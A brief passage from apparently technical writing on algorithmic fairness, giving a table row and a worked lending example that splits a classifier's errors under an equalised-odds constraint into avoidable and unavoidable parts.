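| Oracle of Jiang and Dobriban | accuracy after adjusting one given model | test outcomes known |

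A lender can use both kinds of limit to work out where its errors come from. Suppose it has kept only the yes-or-no decisions of its old rule, and its current adjustment for equalised odds makes 360 errors. The best adjustment of those decisions makes 343.3, so choosing better acceptance probabilities would avoid 16.7 errors. The best rule using the full scores makes 312.6, so recovering the scores would avoid another 30.7. That is still 62.6 errors above the unconstrained minimum of 250, a gap the lender can reduce only by relaxing the criterion or collecting better data.
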